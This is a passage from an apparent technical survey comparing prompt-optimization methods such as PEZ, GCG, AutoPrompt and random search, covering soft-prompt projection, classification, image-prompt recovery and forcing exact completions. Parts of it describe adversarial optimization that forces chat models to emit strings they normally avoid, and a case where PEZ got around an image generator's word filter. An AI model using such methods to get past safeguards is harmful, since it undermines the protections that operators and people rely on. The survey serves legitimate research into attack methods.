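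All four soft prompts therefore project to the same hard prompt, a row of ten musical symbols. Given 53 and 93, greedy decoding from that prompt produces one answer, which can't be both the sum, 146, and the product, 4,929. So the hard prompt's average accuracy over the two tasks cannot exceed 50%, except on unusual lists such as 2 and 2, where the sum and the product are equal. The two soft prompts for numbers up to 99 averaged 97.5%. This is the many-to-one mapping from the theory of projection, and it occurred even though nobody had pushed these soft prompts toward a chosen text.

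The researchers attribute the symbol to where a lightly trained prompt happens to be in embedding space. It may be another of the odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found near the centre of the vocabulary.

### Why the measurements differ

The starting point explains much of the disagreement. A vector that starts at a token tends to stay near it, and the speech vectors did not start at tokens. Readable projections are therefore weak evidence that the readable content was learned. In the detection experiments, prompts that started as the object names would probably have projected to more meaningful words than prompts that started as spaces, but they performed worse as soft prompts, with an average score of 9.0 compared with 12.4.

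How far a vector turns also depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. Kielian and colleagues found that the average length of a token embedding, as the model's first layer receives it, ranged from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma 2 2B. Moving a vector by 3 at right angles to an embedding of average length would reduce its cosine similarity to the starting token to 0.32 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only to 0.999 in Gemma 2 2B. Embedding scale may therefore explain why the GPT-OSS vectors hardly turned while those in the other five models did. The learning rate and number of steps are also little use for judging how far a vector travelled unless the embedding length is known.

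Training length also matters. The detection prompts had at most five passes over ten images, which is little training in which to move away from the region around the space token. Khashabi and colleagues trained for far longer, but their penalty kept the vectors close to the target text. Neither result predicts where a soft prompt would project after long training with no penalty, which is the usual setup for optimizing a soft prompt for a forced completion.

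The share of a soft prompt's performance that survives conversion to text depends on which score counts as zero. In the detection study, the projected prompts kept 24% of the improvement over the baseline but 76% of the soft prompts' average score, because the model could already detect some objects without a soft prompt. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into text, which kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 33% that the detection researchers report for their six datasets, because the two percentages have different denominators.

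Unlike a projection method, the translator reads all the vectors together and writes a fluent description of the task, so it doesn't have to choose a separate token for each position. It still lost about two-thirds of the performance, which suggests that nearest-token lookup isn't the only obstacle to putting a soft prompt into words. A larger vocabulary doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) reports that simply making more words available did not improve performance when explaining a soft prompt with discrete words.

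In the detection study, Qwen3-VL-8B also described the objects it was looking for while the soft prompt was active, and these descriptions were condensed into a written instruction. Averaged over 20 datasets, that instruction scored 12.5, compared with 14.7 for the soft prompts and 10.8 for the object names alone. In a control that the substitution test lacks, the same procedure without any soft prompt scored 12.2, so only 0.3 points of the improvement came from the trained vectors.

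## Comparisons on classification and image prompts

Projection looks most competitive on tasks where many different prompts work well. To classify a film review, a model only has to rank "positive" above "negative" or the reverse. To recreate an image, a prompt only has to produce a picture that resembles it. Making a model output an exact ten-token string is a much stricter task, because every token has to be right.

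### Text classification

Wen and colleagues optimized ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large on film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (Amazon) and news stories on four topics (AGNews). They put the prompt before each text and a short template, such as "It was", after it. The model then chose between label words. The table gives the average percent accuracy over five runs at the best of three learning rates.

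| Dataset | AutoPrompt-SGD | FluentPrompt | PEZ | Soft prompt | Soft-hard performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 5.0 |
| AGNews | 74.4 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 92.8 | 15.7 |
| Amazon | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 6.9 |

The last column is the soft prompt's accuracy minus the best hard prompt's, calculated before rounding. The PEZ figures are for runs without the fluency term, which changed accuracy by at most 0.12 points.

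On both review datasets, the three projection methods score within a point of each other. PEZ has a clear lead only on AGNews, where it beats FluentPrompt by 2.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.2.

Much of the accuracy comes from the template. With no prompt in front of the text, GPT-2 Large scores 80.8% on SST-2 and 58.3% on AGNews. PEZ adds 7.3 and 18.7 points, a little over half of what the soft prompt adds in each case. Its prompts are barely readable. One for SST-2, "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay", mixes words for bad films with words for good ones and still works.

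These gaps may overstate how much using real tokens hurts performance. None of the three methods tests a shortlist of token swaps, as coordinate search does, so there may be better hard prompts that they missed.

The gap on AGNews was smaller with little training data. In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues used two or four examples of each topic and put three optimized tokens after the text instead of ten before it. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

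| Examples per topic | Template only | PEZ with fluency term | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 5.8 |

PEZ comes close to the soft prompt here mainly because the soft prompt does much worse with only sixteen examples in total. It scores almost thirteen points lower than in the main experiment, while PEZ scores only three points lower. This comparison is rough because the prompt's length and position also changed. A soft prompt has far more freedom than three tokens, but it needs data to use that freedom well. Some of the three-token prompts made sense, including ones that contained "BBC" or treated the story as a blog post.

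### Reusing prompts on larger models

Wen and colleagues tested the five best SST-2 prompts from each method on four larger models. This comparison has no soft-prompt baseline because soft prompts can't be transferred between models like these.

| Model | Template only | AutoPrompt-SGD | FluentPrompt | PEZ | PEZ with fluency term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (source) | 80.8 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
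| GPT-2 XL, 1.3B | 73.9 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| T5-LM-XL, 3B | 52.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 72.5 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 58.7 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 72.4 |

PEZ prompts improved on the template in every model, by up to 13.7 points. But the template was a weak baseline for the four larger models, and with T5 it barely beat guessing on film reviews. Even with the best transferred prompts, all four did worse than GPT-2 Large did with the template alone.

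The fluency term made almost no difference on the source model but seems to help with transfer. The clearest case is AGNews on GPT-2 XL, where PEZ scored 67.6% with the term and 59.5% without it. The 59.5% is the lowest score of any method, though still above the template's 52.4%, and scores without the term varied a lot between prompts (a standard deviation of 8.6 points).

### Image prompts and CLIP similarity

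For images, PEZ doesn't optimize the score that researchers report. The procedure in the PEZ paper has three steps.

1. PEZ looks for eight tokens with a CLIP encoding as similar as possible to that of the target image.
2. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that uses the same text encoder, draws new pictures from those tokens.
3. A larger CLIP model, which played no part in the search, measures how similar the new pictures are to the target.

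Step 1 takes little compute because it never runs the image generator. The table shows the final similarity, averaged over five runs and 100 images from each collection.

| Images | AutoPrompt-SGD | FluentPrompt | PEZ | CLIP Interrogator | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (web images) | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.707 | 0.408 |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.690 | 0.420 |
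| Celeb-A (faces) | 0.595 | 0.583 | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.451 |
| Lexica (AI-generated art) | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.762 | 0.554 |

PEZ scores higher than both methods that project after every step, but its lead over the better of the two is always less than 0.01. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds keywords from a large list, scores higher than PEZ on three of the four collections. But it uses up to 77 tokens, and its LAION score falls to 0.539 with eight.

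The soft prompts do far worse than the hard prompts from PEZ and the other two projection methods, though all are eight tokens long. The best soft prompt is guaranteed to be at least as good as the best hard one only when both are scored on the same loss. Here the optimizer lowers the loss in step 1, but the table reports the similarity in step 3. A soft prompt can match the image's CLIP vector in ways that do little to guide Stable Diffusion, and restricting the search to real tokens seems to limit this. Hard prompts have a milder form of the same problem. Making them longer always reduced the CLIP loss, but the generated images were best with about 16 tokens.

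Several other experiments in the paper show that different prompts can produce similar images. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to compress long prompts, and as few as three or four tokens still produced pictures with much the same content. They also used it to get around a word filter on Midjourney, a commercial image generator, which had banned the word "Afghan" because of a copyrighted photograph. PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without the word. When Wen and colleagues banned words from that prompt too, PEZ found other prompts that worked.

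### PEZ, GCG and random search on images

In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared PEZ with coordinate search. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten images from each, and tried to recover a prompt from every image. PEZ, GCG and a random search each had 3,000 steps to maximize CLIP similarity. The random search swapped tokens without using a gradient and kept the best swap in each batch.

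GCG reached higher CLIP similarity than PEZ, but PEZ's prompts produced images closer to the originals. They were also closer in meaning to the original prompts, according to a separate text-embedding model. Zou and colleagues found the opposite ranking on language models.

The most likely explanation, and the one Williams and colleagues reach, is that CLIP similarity poorly predicts how good the regenerated image will be. All the optimized prompts scored higher on CLIP similarity than both the prompts that had produced the images and the captions from BLIP-2, an off-the-shelf captioning model. Yet the BLIP-2 captions generally led to better pictures than the optimized prompts. KID and FID both measure the difference between two sets of images, so lower scores are better. PEZ scored 0.048 on KID and 280 on FID, while BLIP-2 scored 0.049 and 270. PRISM, which repeatedly refines its prompts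 with a vision-language model, beat both methods on both measures.

GCG did better at the task both methods were given, so PEZ's win on a score that neither was optimizing doesn't show that PEZ is the better optimizer. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ's prompts stay closer to the subject of the image. For a picture of a goblin covered in moss, PEZ's prompt included "orc", "smiling", "goofy" and "creepy", while GCG's included "cohen", "goog" and "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons.

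GCG and random search also performed about equally well, even though only GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps. Both got close to their best result within about 25 steps, or roughly 12,800 prompts at 512 candidates per step, a tiny sample of the possibilities. This suggests that good prompts for this objective are easy to find, which makes the task a weak test of how well a method searches.

PEZ improved more slowly and erratically than GCG. Its typical prompt was much worse than GCG's, though it occasionally spiked to about the same level. A PEZ run therefore depends heavily on saving the best prompt seen, as in the A-B-C example. PEZ was still much faster overall because each step takes so little compute.

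### Delayed projection

In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) introduced PH2P, a method that optimizes the image generator's own loss instead of CLIP similarity. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to remove noise from images. To score a prompt, PH2P adds known noise to the target image, has the model predict that noise given the prompt, and measures the squared error. A prompt that describes the image well should make the prediction more accurate.

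The prompt affects the loss much more at high noise levels. Mahajan and colleagues tested a picture of a cabin on a snowy mountain and found that the irrelevant prompt "Two dogs playing" had nearly the same loss as the true prompt up to about noise level 400, but the losses separated at higher levels. PH2P therefore uses only levels from 500 up, where the gradient carries more information about the image's content.

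Its "delayed projection" is the same as the PEZ update, but the loss and the optimizer differ. The optimizer is L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss.

PH2P scored higher than PEZ in CLIP similarity on 500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, by 0.77 to 0.72 on MS COCO and by 0.77 to 0.70 on a collection of scenes. Its prompts were also slightly closer to human captions. The improvement can't come from the projection rule, since both methods use the same one. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a more common optimizer, PH2P's COCO score fell to 0.65. When they used all noise levels instead of a subset, it fell to 0.72. PH2P therefore needed both L-BFGS and the subset of noise levels to beat PEZ on COCO, and the optimizer mattered more.

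*PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) compared PH2P with BLIP captions on newer image generators, and PH2P scored much lower. On 100 COCO images with FLUX.1-dev, PH2P had a CLIP score of 0.410 and BLIP had 0.703. On DINO similarity, which compares visual features and is near zero for unrelated pictures, the scores were 0.033 and 0.426. Results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 were similar.

The change of generator may partly explain PH2P's poor result, because PH2P was designed around the internals of an older model. But two other prompt search methods, STEPS and VGD, scored about 0.36 on DINO with FLUX, so optimized prompts don't all fail with the new generators. Mallick and colleagues did not run PEZ.

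### PEZ as a baseline in 2026

Vision-language models have provided much stronger alternatives to PEZ for image prompts. *PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) compared PEZ with a simple method that asks Qwen3-VL for 60 descriptions of the target, generates three images from each, and keeps the description with the best images. This method matched PEZ's CLIP similarity of 0.64 on faces and exceeded PEZ's score on the other four collections, with the largest difference on LAION images (0.79 versus 0.63).

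The comparison isn't entirely fair to PEZ. Buchnick and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods used different image generators, so some of the difference may come from a better generator. The alternative also used finished images to select its prompt, which PEZ does not do. Still, asking for a description is an easy way to get a readable prompt, and there is little reason to use PEZ if the aim is only to recreate a picture.

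PEZ does no better at building image classifiers. Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, adapted it to write prompts for CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. They averaged accuracy over eleven datasets, with either one or sixteen labelled images per class.

| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
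|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a" plus the class name | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| PEZ | 42.4 | 61.1 |
| ProAPO (evolved written descriptions) | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| CoOp (soft prompt) | 59.3 | 73.0 |

With one image per class, PEZ did much worse than the plain template, which uses no labelled images. With sixteen, its accuracy was five percentage points higher than the template's on average. About 60% of that net improvement came from one dataset of satellite images, where PEZ reached 58.1% and the template 24.2%. PEZ was still below the template on five of the eleven datasets, including ImageNet.

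PEZ scored 16.9 points below the soft prompt with one image per class and 11.9 below with sixteen. ProAPO, which combines many sets of written descriptions, reached 63.8% with one image and 70.3% with sixteen. It beat the soft prompt in the one-image setting, so the limits of text don't explain most of PEZ's gap there. With sixteen images, ProAPO trailed the soft prompt by only 2.7 points, though a large ensemble isn't directly comparable to a single prompt.

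The PEZ prompts also transferred badly to a larger version of CLIP, scoring 53.0% compared with 71.1% for the plain template. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the prompts' lack of ordinary meaning. They suggest that strings such as "hey darby pls violets", which began one prompt for pugs, act as codes for one particular model. The benefit of the fluency term in the GPT-2 experiments fits this explanation. The setups also differed, since the GPT-2 prompts were added to a working template, while the optimized tokens in the pug prompt replaced all the text before the class name.

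### Making a model answer in German

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) measured both a soft prompt's projection and a separate search over real tokens. Akar looked for 20-token suffixes that make a model answer English questions in German. The loss was the distance between the model's internal activations and a set of target activations associated with German answers. The study compares soft suffixes, optimized with Adam for 150 steps, with a GCG-style token search run for 250 steps. It describes PEZ but doesn't test it. The table gives the share of 30 questions answered in German.

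| Model | Target strength | Soft suffix | Token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

At the weaker target, soft suffixes did better by 43 and 13 points. At the stronger one, the difference was 7 points on Gemma, but on Qwen the token search did better by 27 points because the soft suffixes often produced empty answers. These figures are rough, since running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the token search's result from 53.3% to 70.0%.

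Akar then replaced each soft vector with the token nearest to it by cosine similarity. The resulting suffixes produced no German answers. The task is lenient, since any German answer counts, and the token search found working suffixes for most questions, but these suffixes were not made up of the tokens nearest to the soft vectors.

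## Comparisons on forcing an exact completion

Methods differ much more when the target is one fixed string. In the best-known test of this kind, from 2023, Zou and colleagues used PEZ to try to make two chat models output each of 100 strings, and it failed on every string with both models.

### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues compiled a set of 500 strings for the purpose and used the first 100 as targets. Strings in the full set are 3 to 44 tokens long, with an average of 16. Chat models normally avoid writing sentences of this kind, so a method has to make a very unlikely output the most likely one.

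Each method had 20 free tokens and 500 steps. The free tokens made up the entire user message, which went into the model's standard chat template.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact matches | Vicuna-7B, loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact matches | Llama-2-7B-Chat, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

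(In one place, the paper's text gives 55% instead of 57% for GCG on Llama-2.)

GCG's results show that most of the targets have a working prompt that PEZ failed to find. On Vicuna, GCG found 20-token hard prompts that forced 88 of the targets, and PEZ missed all 88. On Llama-2, PEZ missed at least 57 targets that have a working prompt.

GCG's losses also show that restricting prompts to real tokens makes little difference for these targets. Loss cannot fall below zero, so even a perfect soft prompt would improve on GCG's average by only about 0.1 on Vicuna and 0.3 on Llama-2. PEZ's loss of 2.3 on Vicuna therefore comes almost entirely from failing to find good hard prompts that exist.

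The experiment doesn't measure a projection gap, because Zou and colleagues didn't project trained soft prompts onto tokens. The table also has no figure for an unoptimized prompt, so it doesn't show how far PEZ improved on its random starting tokens.

With only 100 targets, a method that scores zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. The match rates on Llama-2 are therefore not enough to distinguish PEZ from AutoPrompt, since if the two were equally good, one of them would get all three successes about a quarter of the time. The losses, 4.5 for PEZ and 0.9 for AutoPrompt, do distinguish them.

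### From loss to exact matches

Zou and colleagues' formula defines the loss for the whole target string, but judging by the match rates, the figures in their table are almost certainly averages per token. Greedy decoding always produces the target if the summed loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, so every failed target must have a summed loss of at least that much. AutoPrompt failed on 75 of the 100 Vicuna targets. If the table showed summed losses, AutoPrompt's average would be at least 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52, even with zero loss on the 25 successes. The reported figure is 0.5. For GCG on Llama-2, the minimum is 0.43 × 0.69 = 0.30 and the reported figure is 0.3.

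Rounding makes both figures just possible, but only if every failure was right at the threshold and every success was at complete certainty in two separate experiments. If the figures are averages per token, they don't depend on such a coincidence.

An average loss of L per token corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of e^(−L). On Vicuna, this is e^(−2.3), or 0.10, for PEZ and e^(−0.1), or 0.90, for GCG. These probabilities multiply across the target, so with 16 tokens, the probability of the whole target is about 10⁻¹⁶ for PEZ and about 20% for GCG.

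A typical probability of 0.10 could in principle still produce a match, but each target token would have to rank first at its position with only about 10% of the probability. The model would therefore have to spread its probability over many tokens at every position in the string. Models sometimes do this at the start of a reply, but rarely in the middle of a sentence, where grammar and the preceding words narrow the choice.

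It is more likely that some tokens in each target were easy and others were close to impossible. The average hides this. Here are two made-up 16-token targets with nearly the same average loss:

- Every token has a probability of 0.61. The average loss is 0.49, and greedy decoding is certain to produce the target, because no rival can have more than 0.39.
- Fifteen tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.001. The average loss is 0.48, and greedy decoding almost certainly fails at the one bad token.

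A crude model based on the second case shows how steeply matches fall as the loss rises. Suppose every target token is either good, with a probability of 0.95 (a loss of 0.05), or bad, with a probability of 0.001 (a loss of 6.91). Bad tokens turn up at random, and a single one ruins the match. An average loss of L then implies that the share of bad tokens is

f = (L − 0.05) / 6.86

and the chance that a 16-token target contains none is (1 − f)¹⁶.

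| Method and model | Loss per token | Typical token probability | Matches in the crude model | Matches observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 0.1 | 0.90 | 89% | 88% |
| GCG, Llama-2 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 55% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt, Vicuna | 0.5 | 0.61 | 34% | 25% |
| AutoPrompt, Llama-2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 12% | 3% |
| PEZ, Vicuna | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 0% |
| GBDA, Vicuna | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.02% | 0% |
| PEZ, Llama-2 | 4.5 | 0.011 | under 0.00001% | 0% |
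| GBDA, Llama-2 | 5.0 | 0.007 | under 0.000001% | 0% |

The close agreement for GCG is partly luck, because the two token probabilities are arbitrary and real targets vary in length and difficulty. The model also overestimates AutoPrompt's match rate. But under the model, PEZ's match rate of zero is unsurprising, because at a loss of 2.3 about a third of the tokens are bad. In a 16-token target that is about five tokens, and all of them would have to be fixed to get an exact match.

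Exact match is therefore a poor way to compare two weak methods. If PEZ had halved its loss on Llama-2 from 4.5 to 2.25, its match rate would very probably still have been zero. Among stronger methods, small differences in loss greatly affect the match rate. On Vicuna, it rose from 25% to 88% as the loss fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

### How much compute each method had

The comparison wasn't an equal one. PEZ and GBDA each optimized 16 random starting prompts side by side for every target and kept the best at the end. GCG worked on one prompt. With a backward pass again counted as two forward passes, the totals for one target are:

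| | PEZ | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts optimized in parallel | 16 | 1 |
| Cost of one step, in forward passes | 48 | 515 |
| Cost of 500 steps | 24,000 | 257,500 |
| Real prompts evaluated | at most 8,000 | 256,000 |

GCG thus used nearly 11 times as much compute as PEZ and evaluated at least 32 times as many real prompts. PEZ's entire run used about as much compute as 47 steps of GCG.

More compute would have helped PEZ a little, but there is a limit to how much more random starts could do. The same budget as GCG's would pay for about 172 starts, which amounts to 10.7 batches of 16. As a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% per batch, the most that 10.7 independent batches could be expected to reach is

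1 − 0.97^10.7 ≈ 28%

This is a generous ceiling. It takes the highest rate the data allow and assumes that all targets are equally easy. If 3% of the targets were easy for PEZ and the rest impossible, extra starts would add almost nothing. With the crude model's rate of 0.2% per batch, the same sum gives about 2%. Even 28% would only put PEZ level with AutoPrompt on Vicuna, a long way short of GCG's 88%. (The calculation doesn't cover longer runs, which might help more than extra starts or less.)

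AutoPrompt forced Vicuna to produce 25% of the targets, using the same number of steps and the same batch size as GCG. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt therefore can't come from a larger budget, although many of AutoPrompt's candidates may have been repeats. GCG's lead over PEZ could partly come from compute.

PEZ's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. Zou and colleagues ran it with Adam and a learning rate that shrinks toward zero over the run, but their description of the baselines doesn't give the rate or explain how they chose it. It is also unclear whether "choose the best upon completion" means the best prompt seen at any point or the best of the 16 final prompts. The difference could matter for PEZ, because its prompt can jump between good and bad tokens until the last step. GCG was their own method, so they had more reason to get its settings right than those of its rivals.

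Jones and colleagues ban prompts from sharing tokens with the target. Zou and colleagues describe no such ban, and without one the task may have been easier for every method they compared. With 20 free tokens and an average target of 16 tokens, a prompt usually had room to include much of the target.

### Short targets on GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues had already tested fixed outputs on much easier targets. They compared GBDA with two coordinate searches, AutoPrompt and their own ARCA, but didn't include PEZ. Their models were GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which aren't chat models and so haven't been trained to avoid particular replies.

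In one test, Jones and colleagues used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022 as targets. They ran each method five times per name, over a range of prompt lengths, and counted a run as a success if greedy decoding produced the name. They repeated the test with prompts limited to lowercase tokens, because many of the nonsensical prompts that work are lists of capitalized words. The table shows average success rates.

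| Model and permitted tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% | 5% or less |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% | 5% or less |

The ban on shared tokens also covered near copies, so a prompt couldn't use "senators" to force "senator". The successes therefore come from real associations in the model or from accidental quirks of it, not from simple repetition.

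A second test used short phrases from online comments: 68 of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three tokens. The prompts were two to eight tokens long. All three methods failed more than half the time on the three-token phrases, and GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-2. When Jones and colleagues counted only the phrases that at least one run of any method had forced, the three-token success rates on GPT-2 were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

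GBDA's failure here is harder to attribute to too little tuning or compute than its failure in Zou and colleagues' test. Jones and colleagues tried six learning rates, from 0.005 to 1, and used the best. They ran eight random starts in parallel for 200 iterations so that GBDA would use about as much compute as the other methods. On the comment phrases, a GBDA run took 20.4 seconds, while ARCA took an average of 11.5 seconds to find a working prompt for a three-token target.

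Taking the most probable token at each position instead of sampling may have hurt the relaxed method's results. But the gap is very large, and the targets are only a few tokens long. A relaxed method that can rarely force a senator's name on GPT-2 was unlikely to force a 16-token sentence on Llama-2.

Comparing ARCA with AutoPrompt isolates the effect of a better shortlist, because when the output is fixed, the methods differ only in that ARCA averages gradients, here at 32 random tokens. Both then evaluate the top 32 candidates. ARCA's ranking raised the success rate on GPT-2 from 58% to 72%, and from 30% to 55% with lowercase prompts. So the gradient can matter a good deal when a search evaluates only 32 tokens at a time.

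### Fourteen optimizers under one compute limit

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) addressed the question of compute by giving 14 optimizers the same budget. They reimplemented the optimizers in a single code library and ran them on four more recent models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B.

Each prompt was a fixed request followed by a suffix the optimizer could change, and the target was a fixed opening for the model's reply. Each optimizer ran three times on each of 15 requests, with different random seeds, for 45 runs per optimizer on each model and 180 in all.

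Every run had a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, about as many as one original GCG run uses. On an 8-billion-parameter model, that is enough for roughly 257,500 forward passes with inputs of about 73 tokens, or for some 86,000 steps of PEZ on a single prompt. In Zou and colleagues' test, PEZ ran for 500 steps on each of 16 prompts, or 8,000 steps in total.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimizers within each run from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. Using the lowest loss suits PEZ better than using the loss of its final prompt, because a good prompt counts even if PEZ later replaces it. An optimizer that was no better or worse than the others overall would average 7.5.

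PEZ and GBDA still ranked near the bottom, as did two beam searches, which build a prompt by extending several promising candidates at once. HotFlip, the oldest and most basic method, was clearly the worst. The top two methods were both variants of GCG. PAL, which slightly changes how GCG samples candidates, had a mean rank of about 3, and MAC, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, had about 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for GCG itself.

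The order was much the same at smaller budgets, where PAL and MAC stayed on top. PEZ evidently didn't take the lead there, though its steps take little compute, which might have been expected to help. Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the comparison on a text-search task with four embedding models, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

These results remove the most serious objection to the 2023 comparison, but they are evidence about loss, not exact matches. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so an optimizer that always came second would have the same mean rank whether the gap was small or large.

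PEZ may also have performed below its best, since Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that they didn't tune each optimizer for each setting and model. They checked their version of GCG against a popular implementation, nanoGCG, on Gemma-3-12B. The two reached similar average losses, 0.60 and 0.63, and theirs did better in 25 of 45 paired runs. This is good evidence that their GCG is faithful, but the check didn't cover PEZ.

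The same check shows why a limit on operations is fairer than a limit on time. Both programs ran the same algorithm for 500 steps on the same kind of GPU, but one took about 60 minutes and the other about 149, so a time limit would have favored the better-written program. Some optimizers, including the beam searches, stopped before using a tenth of the operations allowed, which partly explains their low ranks.

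Forcing an exact completion was not easy on newer models either. If GCG's loss of 0.60 on Gemma-3-12B is an average per token, the typical token probability is 0.55. That is lower than in either of the 2023 experiments, but the targets were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model is harder to steer.

### A search with no gradient

One of the 14 optimizers, RAL, is the same as PAL except that it replaces the gradient with random numbers. It therefore shortlists swaps at random, measures each one on the model, and keeps the best. RAL's mean rank was about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from GCG's 4.5 and well ahead of PEZ.

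Under the same compute limit, RAL finds lower losses than PEZ, a projection method, even though PEZ has an accurate gradient at every step and RAL has none. RAL instead compares many alternatives, while PEZ follows its gradient without comparing any. At least on this task, testing tokens directly seems to help more than having the gradient.

If one in every hundred possible swaps would lower the loss, a batch of 512 random swaps has a 99.4% chance of including at least one improvement, so a blind search can make progress on nearly every step. The chance falls to 40% if only one swap in a thousand helps, and to 5% if only one in ten thousand does.

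Blind search should therefore work well early on, when many changes would improve the prompt, and slow down as improvements become rare. An exact match requires a very low loss, so the gradient may matter more for exact matches than we would infer from RAL's rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures don't include match rates, so we can't tell from them whether this is true.

Batch size also matters. In Jones and colleagues' tests, AutoPrompt and ARCA measured shortlists of 32 tokens. If one token in a thousand were helpful, a random shortlist of that size would contain an improvement only 3% of the time. This probably explains why a better ranking helped ARCA so much, while RAL worked without one.

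The gradient is still useful. RAL is level with GCG partly because it has PAL's improved sampling, which GCG lacks. The proper comparison is between RAL and PAL, which differ only in whether the gradient is real. The real gradient improves the mean rank from about 5 to about 3. This fits the finding by Cardoso and colleagues that helpful swaps are more common among the tokens the gradient ranks highly.

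The size of that advantage is somewhat uncertain. Ben-Tov and Sharif treat a difference in mean rank of more than 1.48 as significant, the threshold their test gives for 180 independent runs. But the runs are not fully independent, since each combination of request and model appears three times with different seeds. Counting each combination once would leave 60 results and raise the threshold to about 2.6, and neither PAL's lead over RAL nor its lead over GCG would then be significant.

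Measuring candidates isn't enough by itself. Beam searches also measure real prompts and still ranked poorly, though they often stopped early. GCG also differs from PEZ in swapping only one token per step, which keeps the rest of a prompt that already works fairly well. PEZ can change several tokens at once, and its update has no mechanism for returning to the previous prompt if the new combination is worse.

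Random search also matched GCG in the image-prompt tests by Williams and colleagues. RAL's performance on language models makes it less plausible that this happened only because the task was easy.

Continuous optimization may still be a way to force completions. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report that a method built on relaxed token weights reached the lowest losses on random target strings. PGD, which also uses relaxed weights, reached a mean loss below 0.1 on Vicuna.

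## Experiments that recover a known input

In these experiments, researchers run a model on a chosen input, keep part of what the model computes, and test whether an optimizer can recover that input. Only the original input counts as correct, whereas a search for a forcing prompt succeeds with any prompt that produces the target.

The difficulty of recovering a known input depends mostly on what the experiment keeps from the model's run on that input. Many inputs can produce the same output text, but usually only one produces a given set of next-token probabilities. Hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each position in its layers, also allow an optimizer to recover the input one token at a time. *PTP* (2026) treats recovering the exact tokens as a stricter goal than recovering the meaning, and notes that only exact recovery requires access to the model's tokenizer.

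### How much the output reveals

There are more than 10¹⁴ possible three-token inputs but only about 50,000 possible one-token outputs, so one token of output text can't identify the input, however good the search. *GPT, But Backwards* tests its method, SODA, on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The table gives the percentage of random one- to three-token inputs that SODA recovered exactly within 1,000 steps.

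| What SODA had for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| The top token's score | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| The top 10 scores | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| The top 100 scores | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 scores | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

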